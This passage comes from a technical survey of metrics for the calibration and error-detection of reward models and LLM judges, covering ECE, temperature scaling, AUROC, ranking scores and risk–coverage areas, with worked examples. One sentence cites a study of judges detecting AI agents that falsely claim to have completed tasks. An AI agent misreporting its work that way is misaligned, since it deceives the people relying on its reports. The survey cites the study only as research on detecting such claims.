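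*TUR-DPO* (2026), a method for training language models on preferences, uses ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1, which is a common choice. If each pair is counted in both orders, the bins below 0.5 mirror those above it, so only five are distinct. Equal-width bins also hold very uneven numbers of pairs if most predictions lie near 0.5, and the gaps between predicted and observed preference rates are then noisy in the high-confidence bins, which hold few pairs. Bins with equal numbers of pairs even out the noise, but the top bin may stretch from 0.8 to 1 and mix quite different predictions.

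*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper bounds on the bias of the binned estimate of expected calibration error (ECE), for both equal-width and equal-mass bins, and uses them to find the number of bins that minimizes the bound. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) lists two alternatives. Adaptive ECE fits the bin boundaries to the data, and smooth ECE replaces hard boundaries with smoothing.

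*V-ECE* (2026) tackles the upward bias by using separate data for two steps. Roughly, for the average absolute gap, the tester uses one part of the data to determine whether the model is too confident or too cautious at each level, then measures the gaps on the other part, counting a gap as negative if it goes the opposite way. For a perfectly calibrated model, the positive and negative gaps average out to zero. Errors in the first step can only lower the expected estimate, so the risk is now of missing real miscalibration rather than reporting miscalibration that doesn't exist.

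### Rescaling by temperature

If a model is overconfident throughout, a simple correction often helps. Temperature scaling divides the difference between the two rewards by a number $T$ before converting it to a probability:

$$p_{\text{cal}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{T}\right)$$

A $T$ above 1 moves all predictions towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 moves them away. *TUR-DPO* describes the standard procedure of choosing the $T$ that minimizes log loss on held-out data.

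For the example model, the best temperature is about 1.5 (fitted, for simplicity, on the same 1,000 pairs). It lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.88, close to the observed 86 percent, and reduces the ECE from 0.05 to 0.017. But it also lowers a confidence of 0.55, which was already accurate, to 0.53, because the same temperature applies to every prediction.

The correction changes neither the model's choices nor the order of the pairs by confidence. If the example model chose wrongly on 28 of the pairs it assigned a probability of 0.95, it still chooses wrongly on the same 28. So a developer can improve ECE this way without making the uncertainty any better at distinguishing errors from correct choices.

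Some cases are beyond its reach:

- Suppose pairs with a confidence of 0.90 are right 82 percent of the time on maths and 98 percent on casual chat, in equal numbers. The pooled frequency is 90 percent, so the pooled gap is 0 and there is nothing for a shared temperature to correct. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of small models that pick from given options, acknowledges this limit even though it fits a separate temperature for each type of question. Testers should compute ECE for each category of prompt as well as overall.
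- A model may report rounded probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* examined one that rounds to two decimals and put exactly 1.00 on a single option in about three quarters of its answers. Dividing an infinite difference by $T$ leaves it infinite, so no temperature changes those answers.
- If every held-out choice happens to be right, log loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and there is no best temperature.

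When several people have judged each pair, the target for fitting $T$ also matters. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* fits $T$ to the full distribution of annotators' answers, so if three of four people prefer A, the target is 0.75. Using the majority label would make the target 1 and push $T$ towards values that give overconfident probabilities.

A temperature that works on one set of responses may also fail on another. Park and colleagues studied process reward models, which score partial solutions to maths problems. They treated each score as the chance that the language model will reach the right answer, and estimated the true chance by having the language model finish each partial solution repeatedly. The scores were mostly too high. Depending on which of six language models wrote the solutions, ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, and from 0.24 to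 0.51 on harder problems from the AIME competition. Temperature scaling and two more flexible corrections typically failed on the AIME problems.

The paper's own method retrains the reward model's last layer to predict quantiles of the success chance, and it cut ECE on the AIME problems to below 0.10 for all six language models. Some of that improvement was easy to get, though. The weakest language model, Llama-3.2-1B, solved only 0.4 percent of the problems, so predicting almost zero every time nearly explains its ECE of 0.004. Its error is 0.13 when every bin counts equally regardless of size.

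### Calibration of bounds

Since ECE does not account for the width of reward intervals, *RewardUQ* adds a separate metric for them. It first converts each pair of intervals into a lower and an upper bound on the preference probability. Suppose the rewards of 2.0 and 0.8 in the earlier pair each have an interval that extends 0.5 in both directions. The largest plausible difference is 2.5 − 0.3 = 2.2 and the smallest is 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2, so the preference probability lies between 0.55 and 0.90.

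The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) penalizes a bound only if the observed frequency falls outside it. For lower bounds, sorted into bins:

$$\text{EBCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\max\big(\text{average lower bound}_m - \text{observed frequency}_m,\ 0\big)$$

A bin with an average lower bound of 0.60 and an observed frequency of 0.55 contributes a gap of 0.05. If the average lower bound were 0.30, the bin would contribute nothing. The same formula covers upper bounds, because entering each pair in both orders turns every upper bound into a lower bound for the swapped pair.

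Very wide intervals satisfy this metric trivially. If the intervals in the example extended 3 each way, the bounds would be about 0.01 and 0.999, and almost no frequency could fall outside them. The width in *RewardUQ* depends on a multiplier that the researchers set by hand to 2 for two methods and 0.5 for another. Combining the extremes of both intervals widens the bounds further. If the errors in the two rewards are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of their difference is 1.4 times that of one reward, but this method effectively uses 2 times. A low EBCE should therefore be reported with the average width or another measure that penalizes wide intervals, such as the ranking score that *RewardUQ* also uses.

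*RewardUQ* compares four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that share one frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight adapters, which are sets of small trainable matrices inside the language model;
- a Bayesian last layer;
- a method that derives rewards from a language model trained directly on preferences, and gets their spread by randomly switching off parts of the network 20 times.

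The researchers built these on general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on Skywork versions of Qwen 3 with up to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. To save computing, they ran the adapter ensemble and the switching-off method only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs.

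The researchers selected each method's settings on about 1,000 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. They considered only settings with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01, and chose among those by ranking score. Good calibration on UltraFeedback is therefore partly a result of this selection, so the RewardBench figures are more informative. The researchers computed these figures within each of RewardBench's four categories and then averaged them, so that overconfidence in one category could not offset underconfidence in another.

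On RewardBench, the four methods had similar calibration. The main text of *RewardUQ* reports an ECE below 0.10 and a bound error (EBCE) below 0.01, but only for Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For the full range of models and datasets, the appendix reports that *most* methods *typically* stay below 0.10 and 0.04, respectively. The project page says that all methods stay below those limits across configurations. The appendix's wording is safer, since the appendix also describes a sharp rise in EBCE for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

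An ECE below 0.10 is a modest result, since the example model is clearly overconfident with an ECE of 0.05. The smaller models' predictions also concentrated around 0.5, where a low ECE is easy to achieve. Their predictions further from 0.5 were slightly overconfident.

### Quality tiers and longer rankings

Some recent calibration results concern probabilities for ratings rather than preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to give each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. A further training step uses labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" to concentrate the probability in the matching third of the scale. On RewardBench, ECE was 26.7 percent for the underlying 32-billion-parameter language model, 10.6 percent after the main training and 5.2 percent after the further step.

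These figures measure calibration on the three quality tiers, not on preferences between responses, so they are not comparable with those in *RewardUQ*. The further step also trained the model on the same kind of label that the test used. Although calibration on the tiers improved, the model's accuracy at choosing between two responses on RewardBench fell from 91.3 to 88.9 percent.

This model defines the probability that A beats B as the chance that A's rating is strictly higher than B's. Ties therefore count for neither response, and the probabilities of A beating B and B beating A add up to less than 1. A tester would have to split the ties or rescale the probabilities before computing a pairwise ECE.

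*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model calibrated on full rankings of responses is also calibrated on pairs, but that a model calibrated on pairs may be miscalibrated on full rankings. In an example adapted from the paper, a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four orders. People are then evenly divided on every pair, so a reward model that gives all three responses the same reward is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But it implies that each response is the favourite of a third of people, when B is the favourite of only a sixth. This error matters whenever a system picks the best of several responses.

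Thies and colleagues also measured calibration error for existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where one of four responses is right. They converted the four rewards into a probability that each response is the best, pooled these probabilities over all prompts and computed ECE with ten bins. Their formula divides each reward by the sum of the four, but ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards can be negative, so they need to be exponentiated first. Models with lower ECE tended to be more accurate, though not always. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a worse guide to correctness in the last two because a small slip can ruin an answer.

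RewardBench 2 itself may account for part of the overall link. It counts a single response as right, so a model that accurately predicts divided human preferences could appear underconfident on it.

ECE becomes uninformative for full rankings as they get longer. Five responses have 120 possible orders, so the average predicted probability is below 0.01, and the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies are tiny however poor the predictions are. Thies and colleagues found ECEs close to zero for rankings of 15 films, even when they included only the most common orders, although almost all of the same models had high ECEs on pairs and triples. They recommend starting with pairs and moving to longer rankings only if the pairwise ECE is acceptable. A pairwise ECE above 0.1 shows that the model is not calibrated for longer rankings either.

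## Measuring whether uncertainty separates right from wrong judgments

Many uses of uncertainty require only that it rank judgments correctly by their chance of error, which ECE does not measure. For example, a developer who can send only 100 of 1,000 pairs to a better judge wants the 100 on which the reward model is most likely to be wrong. It does not matter whether the model estimates their chance of error at 10 percent or 40 percent, as long as it ranks them highest.

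### Error-detection AUROC

Error-detection AUROC does measure it. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, a tester flags every prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, lowers the threshold step by step, and plots the share of wrong predictions flagged against the share of right predictions flagged. The area under this curve equals the chance that a random wrong prediction is more uncertain than a random right one. The tester can also compute this chance directly by comparing every wrong prediction with every right one:

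$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_w n_r}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{right}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[u_i > u_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[u_i = u_j]\Big)$$

Here $n_w$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of wrong and right predictions, $u$ is the uncertainty score, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores give 0.5 on average. A value of 1 means every wrong prediction is more uncertain than every right one, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to be more certain when it is wrong.

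The 1,000-pair example has 300 wrong and 700 right predictions, so there are 210,000 comparisons between a wrong prediction and a right one. Each of the 90 wrong predictions at a confidence of 0.55 is more uncertain than 590 right ones and ties with 110. Counting each tie as half gives 645 for each of the 90.

| Confidence | Wrong | Right, at higher confidence | Right, at the same confidence | Total, ties as half |
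|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 90 | 590 | 110 | 58,050 |
| 0.65 | 76 | 466 | 124 | 40,128 |
| 0.75 | 62 | 328 | 138 | 24,614 |
| 0.85 | 44 | 172 | 156 | 11,000 |
| 0.95 | 28 | 0 | 172 | 2,408 |
| All | 300 | | | 136,200 |

The AUROC is 136,200 / 210,000, or about 0.65. A perfectly calibrated model with the same five confidence levels would reach only 0.71. When judgments are partly random, some confident predictions turn out wrong by chance, and no uncertainty score can identify them.

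How ties are counted matters for scores that take few values. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) prints a formula that gives ties no credit. Applied literally, it would lower the example's AUROC to 0.55 and give a constant score an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), which studies models that check solutions step by step, tests whether right predictions have higher confidence than wrong ones. This gives the same AUROC if confidence is just the reverse of uncertainty.

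### Only the order counts

Any change that preserves the order of the uncertainty scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling cut the example model's ECE from 0.05 to 0.017 but left its AUROC at 0.65. A model with a confidence of 0.99 on all 700 right predictions and 0.98 on all 300 wrong ones would have an AUROC of 1 and an ECE of about 0.3. If its confidence were 0.70 on every pair, its AUROC would be 0.5 and its ECE would be 0.

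ECE and AUROC can also rank real confidence scores differently. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four language models as judges of response pairs from three benchmarks with human labels. It compared two confidence scores for the same choices: the probability the judge assigned to its choice, and the number it gave when asked how confident it was. For Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench, stated confidence had the better ECE (0.10 against 0.19) but the worse AUROC (0.48 against 0.74). Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, but its AUROC never rose above 0.50. Choosing between the two scores by ECE would therefore usually have selected the one that separated right from wrong judgments no better than chance.

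### A different metric with the same name

Frick and colleagues report an AUROC that evaluates the rewards rather than the uncertainty. They rescale each prompt's rewards to run from 0 to 1 and treat them as predictions that a response is correct. A reward model that picks the correct response in 95 percent of pairs would do well on this metric. But if its margins were just as wide in the other 5 percent, using the margin to detect errors would give an AUROC of 0.5.

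*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports AUROCs for language models that judge whether AI agents completed a task or only said they had. On one benchmark, no combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65. This is the same value as in the 1,000-pair example, but here it measures how well the judges' scores separate real completions from false claims, not whether the judges are uncertain when they are wrong.

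### How many errors the test needs

A common formula for the standard error, the Hanley-McNeil approximation from 1982, needs only the AUROC, written $A$ here, and the two counts:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_r-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_w n_r}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random wrong predictions are both more uncertain than one random right prediction. $Q_2$ approximates the chance that one random wrong prediction is more uncertain than each of two random right ones.

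In the example, the standard error is about 0.02, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 0.69. With the same AUROC but only 30 errors in 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.055 and the interval runs from 0.54 to 0.76, so the uncertainty score could be nearly useless or rather good.

Adding more right predictions hardly reduces the standard error. With 30 wrong predictions, it would still be 0.055 even if the number of right predictions were unlimited. Testing a reward model with 97 percent accuracy therefore takes about 10,000 pairs to collect 300 wrong predictions.

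Results for single categories or criteria often rest on far fewer judgments. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports an AUROC for each criterion with at least 25 pairs, and marks it as impossible to interpret if there are fewer than five right or five wrong judgments. This cutoff is lenient, because an AUROC of 0.65 from 20 right and 5 wrong judgments has a standard error of about 0.15. The standard error formula assumes independent pairs, so test sets with several pairs per prompt need the bootstrap over prompts instead.

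### RewardUQ's ranking score

*RewardUQ* replaces the ordering with a yes-or-no flag. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals around the two rewards do not overlap, and it is right or wrong as usual. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ the numbers of these that are confident. The ranking score is

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F + \alpha T}$$

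where α lies between 0 and 1. The score rewards confidence in right predictions and penalizes it in wrong ones.

At α = 0, it is the share of right predictions that are confident, $a = CT/T$, minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, $b = CF/F$. This is closely related to AUROC. Treat the flag as an uncertainty score with two values, high for unconfident predictions and low for confident ones. A wrong prediction is more uncertain than a right one with probability $(1-b)a$, and they tie with probability $(1-b)(1-a) + ab$. Counting ties as half gives

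$$\text{AUROC} = (1-b)a + \tfrac12\big[(1-b)(1-a) + ab\big] = \frac{1 + a - b}{2} = \frac{1 + RS_0}{2}$$

At α = 1, both denominators equal the total number of pairs, so the score is the share of all pairs judged confidently and correctly minus the share judged confidently but incorrectly. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

Any single score will be the same for some very different models. The table shows three of the paper's invented examples, each tested on 110 pairs, with the score at all three values of α.

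| Model | Right, confident | Right, unconfident | Wrong, confident | Wrong, unconfident | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

At α = 1, the score does not depend on whether unconfident predictions are right, so models 1 and 2 tie even though model 1 is right on 100 pairs and model 2 on only 48. At α = 0, models 1 and 3 tie even though model 3 is confident on 75 pairs and model 1 on only 42. At α = 0.2, model 2 ranks first despite being wrong more often than right, because it is unconfident on 60 of its 62 errors.

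The compromise value can also be positive for a flag that carries no information. If the model in the 1,000-pair example flagged every prediction as confident, its score at α = 0.2 would be 0.24. A model with 90 percent accuracy that did the same would score 0.62. Both flags would have an AUROC of 0.5. A higher ranking score may therefore reflect better rewards, better uncertainty estimates or both.

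The flag also depends on how wide the researchers make the intervals. If each interval extends β times the standard deviation $u$ in both directions, the intervals are separate exactly when

$$\frac{|r_A - r_B|}{u_A + u_B} > \beta$$

Computing the AUROC of the ratio on the left avoids the need to choose β, which *RewardUQ* set to different values for different methods.

On RewardBench, the Bayesian last layer had the best ranking score of the four methods in most settings, but it fell behind the ensemble of small networks when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian last layer and the ensemble both leave the language model unchanged, and they did much better on the Skywork models, which were already trained on preferences, than on general-purpose Qwen 3. On Qwen 3, they also did worse than the two methods that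 train the language model. Part of the Skywork models' advantage comes from better rewards, since these models were more accurate as well as more often confident when right.

Larger models scored better, but the gains shrank with size. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence in the larger models, because confident errors fell more slowly with size than confident correct predictions rose.

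### Comparing reward models with different errors

A higher AUROC doesn't always mean better uncertainty, because each reward model is tested on its own errors. Suppose the model in the 1,000-pair example is improved. Its confidence stays the same on every pair, but it now correctly judges 60 of the 90 pairs it had gotten wrong at 0.55 confidence, and 40 of the 76 it had gotten wrong at 0.65. Accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, and the model makes no new mistakes. Yet the AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.50, because the improvement removed the errors that were easiest to detect and the model made most of the remaining ones with higher confidence.

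*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) concludes that such AUROCs cannot be compared directly between models, except when the task is detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the same inputs count as unfamiliar for every model. Even two uncertainty methods built on one network can have this problem. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) gives the example of averaging many predictions made with parts of the network switched off. The average can favour a different answer from the original prediction, which changes the set of errors to be detected.

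Critics of AUROC constructed a classifier whose AUROC rose as they made it wrong on more images, but it is less clear how much this matters in practice. In response, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy across 523 real image classifiers. The model with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate. AUROC therefore did not favour weak models in general, but comparisons between particular models could still be unfair.

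Holding the choices fixed solves the problem. In *Asymmetric Duos*, Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) averaged the outputs of a large image classifier and a much smaller one, using learned weights. This improved both accuracy and AUROC. To separate the two effects, they kept the large model's original answers and took only the uncertainty from the weighted average. AUROC still improved by a similar amount, so the uncertainty itself had improved.

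To compare the uncertainty scores of two separate reward models, a tester can use only the pairs on which both models choose the same response. Both models are then wrong on the same pairs, so their scores are tested against the same errors. But this leaves out every pair on which the models disagree, and those may include the most interesting ones.

### Results for language-model judges

Most recent AUROC figures come from language models prompted to act as judges, which do the same job as reward models but are trained differently. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that gives probabilities along with its judgments. Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 when it chose between two responses, and 0.84 and 0.74 on two datasets of yes-or-no checks. When it rated responses on a scale, the AUROC was close to chance (0.60 and 0.55).

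Badshah and colleagues found similar values for pairs. In their own method, they show the judge each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities, so a preference for whichever response comes first tends to cancel out. They also tested a simpler score that records only whether the judge picks the same response both times.

| Confidence score | Source of the choice | AUROC across 12 combinations |
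|---|---|---|
| Probability of the choice | One order | 0.66–0.80 |
| Stated confidence | One order | 0.45–0.50 |
| Agreement between the two orders | Both orders | 0.66–0.77 |
| Averaged probability | Both orders | 0.69–0.82 |

The averaged probability beat simple agreement in all 12 combinations. Both scores apply to the same choices, so the comparison is fair, and it suggests that reducing probabilities to votes discards useful information. The averaged probability also beat the one-order probability every time, by 0.001 to 0.073, but those two scores apply to different choices.

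More elaborate scores do not always help. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) has a judge imitate several human annotators, using examples of their preferences, and uses the agreement among the simulated annotators as the confidence score. For GPT-4, this improved AUROC by 13 percent over popular confidence measures. When Badshah and colleagues tried the same idea on two smaller Qwen models, it had a lower AUROC than the plain one-order probability on all three benchmarks. The method may need a strong judge, though the two papers also differ in other ways.

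### Does an ensemble add anything to the reward margin?

The corresponding baseline for a reward model is the margin, which in theory can be impossible to beat. If a model's confidence equalled its true chance of being right on every pair, ranking by confidence would give the highest expected AUROC, and an ensemble's spread could not improve it. A low ECE doesn't show that the model meets this condition, because it only requires confidence to match accuracy on average. The spread can help where confidence is misleading, for example if the model is overconfident on unfamiliar prompts and the ensemble members disagree more there.

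An ensemble can also improve the margin itself, because averaging several models' rewards may give a better margin than any one of them. This needs no measure of disagreement. A test should therefore separate the two:

1. Take the choices from the ensemble's average reward, so that every score faces the same errors.
2. Compute the AUROC of the average margin, and of the spread in the members' reward differences.
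3. On part of the data, fit a simple formula that predicts errors from the margin and the spread together. Measure its AUROC on the rest, and bootstrap the difference from the margin alone.

The third step answers the question. Suppose the spread in the 1,000-pair example is high on 80 percent of the pairs with a confidence of 0.55 or 0.65 and on 20 percent of the others, whether or not the choice is right. Its AUROC is 0.57, which is better than chance, but among pairs with the same confidence it is unrelated to errors, so it adds nothing to the margin. Conversely, a spread with a lower AUROC than the margin can still improve the combination of the two.

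Published studies of reward models mostly do not run this test. *RewardUQ* does not include the margin among its methods, and its flag already depends on the margin. If every response had the same $u$, the flag would only separate wide margins from narrow ones, and it could still score well.

Xu and colleagues keep their epistemic score separate from the margin and find that accuracy falls as the score rises. They report p-values below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench, but with thousands of pairs even a modest relationship gives a tiny p-value. If the test treated each pair as one observation, the p-values and accuracies correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.68 and 0.64. Their experiments mainly compare the score with choosing pairs at random, which the margin would probably beat too. Pan and colleagues also use random selection as their simplest baseline. Ensembles and other established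 methods generally beat it, but not consistently across three preference datasets.

Gleave and Irving compared the two kinds of score as ways to choose training data. One version of their method picked the comparisons with the lowest confidence, and another picked those with the most disagreement among ensemble members. After 4,096 comparisons, neither produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

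*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) is more encouraging. It finds that, for models that score individual steps of a solution, the uncertainty in a single prediction and the spread of an ensemble's predictions complement each other. This result also concerns choosing training data, where the aim is to find informative examples, which are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

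Work on image classifiers gives some reason for doubt. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that disagreement among ensemble members contributed little to uncertainty on unfamiliar data, and that a larger single model could match the ensemble's benefits. The gains in *Asymmetric Duos* likewise came from averaging outputs, without a separate measure of disagreement. There still seems to be no direct AUROC comparison of spread and margin for reward models, although anyone who has run an ensemble on a labelled test set already has the data to make one.

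## Measuring what is gained by withholding or referring uncertain judgments

Developers can withhold judgments that have a high uncertainty score, for example by dropping those pairs from a training set, or refer them to a person or a stronger model. AUROC compares uncertainty scores, but it doesn't show how many errors either step would remove.

### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose a reward model keeps only the judgments whose confidence $c_i$ is at least a threshold τ. Coverage is the share of judgments it keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

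$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one. (Pan and colleagues use a version for continuous rewards.) Lowering the threshold step by step traces the risk–coverage curve. For the 1,000-pair example:

| Lowest confidence kept | Coverage | Errors among kept pairs | Selective risk | Selective risk with perfect ordering |
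|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 28 of 200 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 40% | 72 of 400 | 18% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 134 of 600 | 22% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 80% | 210 of 800 | 26% | 12.5% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 30% |

The curve of error against coverage rises steadily from 14 to 30 percent. An uninformative score would give a flat line at 30 percent. A perfect score would rank all 700 correct judgments first, so the curve would stay at zero up to 70 percent coverage and then rise to 30 percent.

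A measured curve is least reliable at its left end, where it is based on the fewest pairs. The 14 percent figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points. At 2 percent coverage only 20 pairs remain, so one more error raises the risk by 5 points.

### The area under the curve

AURC summarizes the curve as the average selective risk over all coverage levels:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

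where $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident judgments. Lower is better, and the example scores 0.207. Ties need care here. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores for image classifiers, uses the expected risk under a random order within each group of tied cases. Software that keeps the order of the data file instead could give a constant score an AURC of 0.05 rather than 0.30, if the file happened to list all the right judgments first.

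AURC gives confident errors the most weight, because an error raises the risk at its own position and at every later one. In large samples, as Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, each error has a weight of

$$-\ln(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the share of judgments with lower confidence. The weights average 1 over all judgments. An error at the median has a weight of 0.69, and an error with higher confidence than 99 percent of judgments has a weight of 4.6. In the example, the 28 errors at a confidence of 0.95 are 9 percent of all errors but account for 35 percent of the AURC. The 90 errors at 0.55 are 30 percent of the errors and account for 5 percent.

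AURC also depends on overall accuracy. If the confidence is uninformative, AURC equals the error rate, so a reward model with 15 percent errors and useless confidence would score 0.15, which is better than the example's score. A common correction, excess AURC, subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering of the same judgments. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since the model with useless confidence still scores better, at 0.138 compared with 0.157 for the example.

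Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, include a version that rescales the area between a random and a perfect ordering:

$$\text{normalized AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Averaging the five points in the table gives 0.221 for the example, 0.300 for a random ordering and 0.085 for a perfect one. The example therefore closes (0.300 − 0.221) / (0.300 − 0.085), or about 37 percent, of the gap between random and perfect ordering. A higher percentage is better. Using all 1,000 points also gives 37 percent, and the model with useless confidence gets 0.

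As with AUROC, no real score should be expected to reach the maximum. A perfectly calibrated model with the example's five confidence levels would close 54 percent of the distance to the maximum, and mistakes in the labels would also keep its curve from falling below a certain level.

### Does AURC weight the right errors?

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC puts far too much weight on confident errors. An invented case with ten judgments reproduces their objection. Position 1 is the most confident judgment, and the last column is their proposed replacement, AUGRC:

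| Model | Positions of the errors | Error rate | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 5, 6 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 30% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

A and B have the same error rate and AUROC, but A's AURC is twice as high because its most confident judgment is wrong. C makes more errors than A and is worse at detecting them, yet its AURC is better.

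Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. AURC ranked a method with lower accuracy and lower AUROC above another because a few of the other method's 446 errors were very confident. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may amplify mistakes in the labels. This is a concern for preference data, where people often disagree about the right answer.

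Their replacement uses generalized risk, which divides the errors among kept judgments by all judgments instead of only the kept ones. For the 1,000-pair example it is 2.8, 7.2, 13.4, 21.0 and 30.0 percent at the five coverage levels. AUGRC is the area under this curve, and for right-or-wrong judgments it depends only on AUROC and accuracy $a$:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

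The example scores 0.119. Among 13 confidence scores for image classifiers, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

It follows from the formula that AUGRC, rescaled so that random ordering scores 0 and perfect ordering scores 1, equals 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.30 in the example. AUGRC therefore always ranks two uncertainty scores for the same choices as AUROC does, and it adds information only when accuracy also differs. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) notes that computing the area with rectangles instead of trapezoids adds a term proportional to the error rate, which can change the outcome of a close comparison.

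Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC as their main metric. They want confident errors to weigh heavily, because a system that withholds only uncertain predictions accepts these errors without review. AUGRC gives less weight to low coverage, the region they care about. The choice made little difference, as the rankings under the two metrics had a rank correlation of 0.91. They concede that excess AURC still depends on the classifier's error rate, so they report it alongside a measure of classification performance.

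Both positions are reasonable for different uses. A developer who keeps only the most confident tenth of pairs should avoid model A, which AURC reflects but AUGRC does not. A developer who already knows the coverage needs neither area and can use the selective risk at that coverage, as Traub and colleagues recommend.

None of these metrics accounts for how serious each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk at every coverage level even when one of them fails to withhold the more serious errors. For example, a reward model that confidently prefers a dangerous answer can have the same risk-coverage curve as one that confidently prefers a slightly clumsy answer.

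### Guaranteeing a target error rate

Many developers set an acceptable error rate and want to keep as many judgments as possible within it. Coverage at a target risk measures the share they can keep. If the target is 20 percent, the model in the example can keep the 400 pairs with a confidence of at least 0.85, where the risk is 18 percent. Adding the next group would raise the risk to 22 percent, so the coverage at this target is 40 percent.

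The 18 percent is only an estimate, though. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, point out that a threshold which meets the target on held-out data can miss it on new data by chance. The remedy is to require that an upper confidence bound on the risk meets the target. *Trust or Escalate* does this for language models that judge response pairs:

1. Choose a target risk and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10 percent.
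2. Start from a very strict threshold. From the number of held-out pairs above it and the errors among them, compute the upper bound. This is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still occur at least 10 percent of the time.
3. Lower the threshold as long as the bound stays below the target, and use the last threshold that passed.

In the example, 28 errors in 200 pairs give a bound of 17.7 percent, which passes, but 72 errors in 400 pairs give 20.7 percent, which fails. The guaranteed coverage is therefore 20 percent instead of 40. With ten times as many held-out pairs and the same error rates, the second bound would be 18.8 percent and the guaranteed coverage would be 40 percent.

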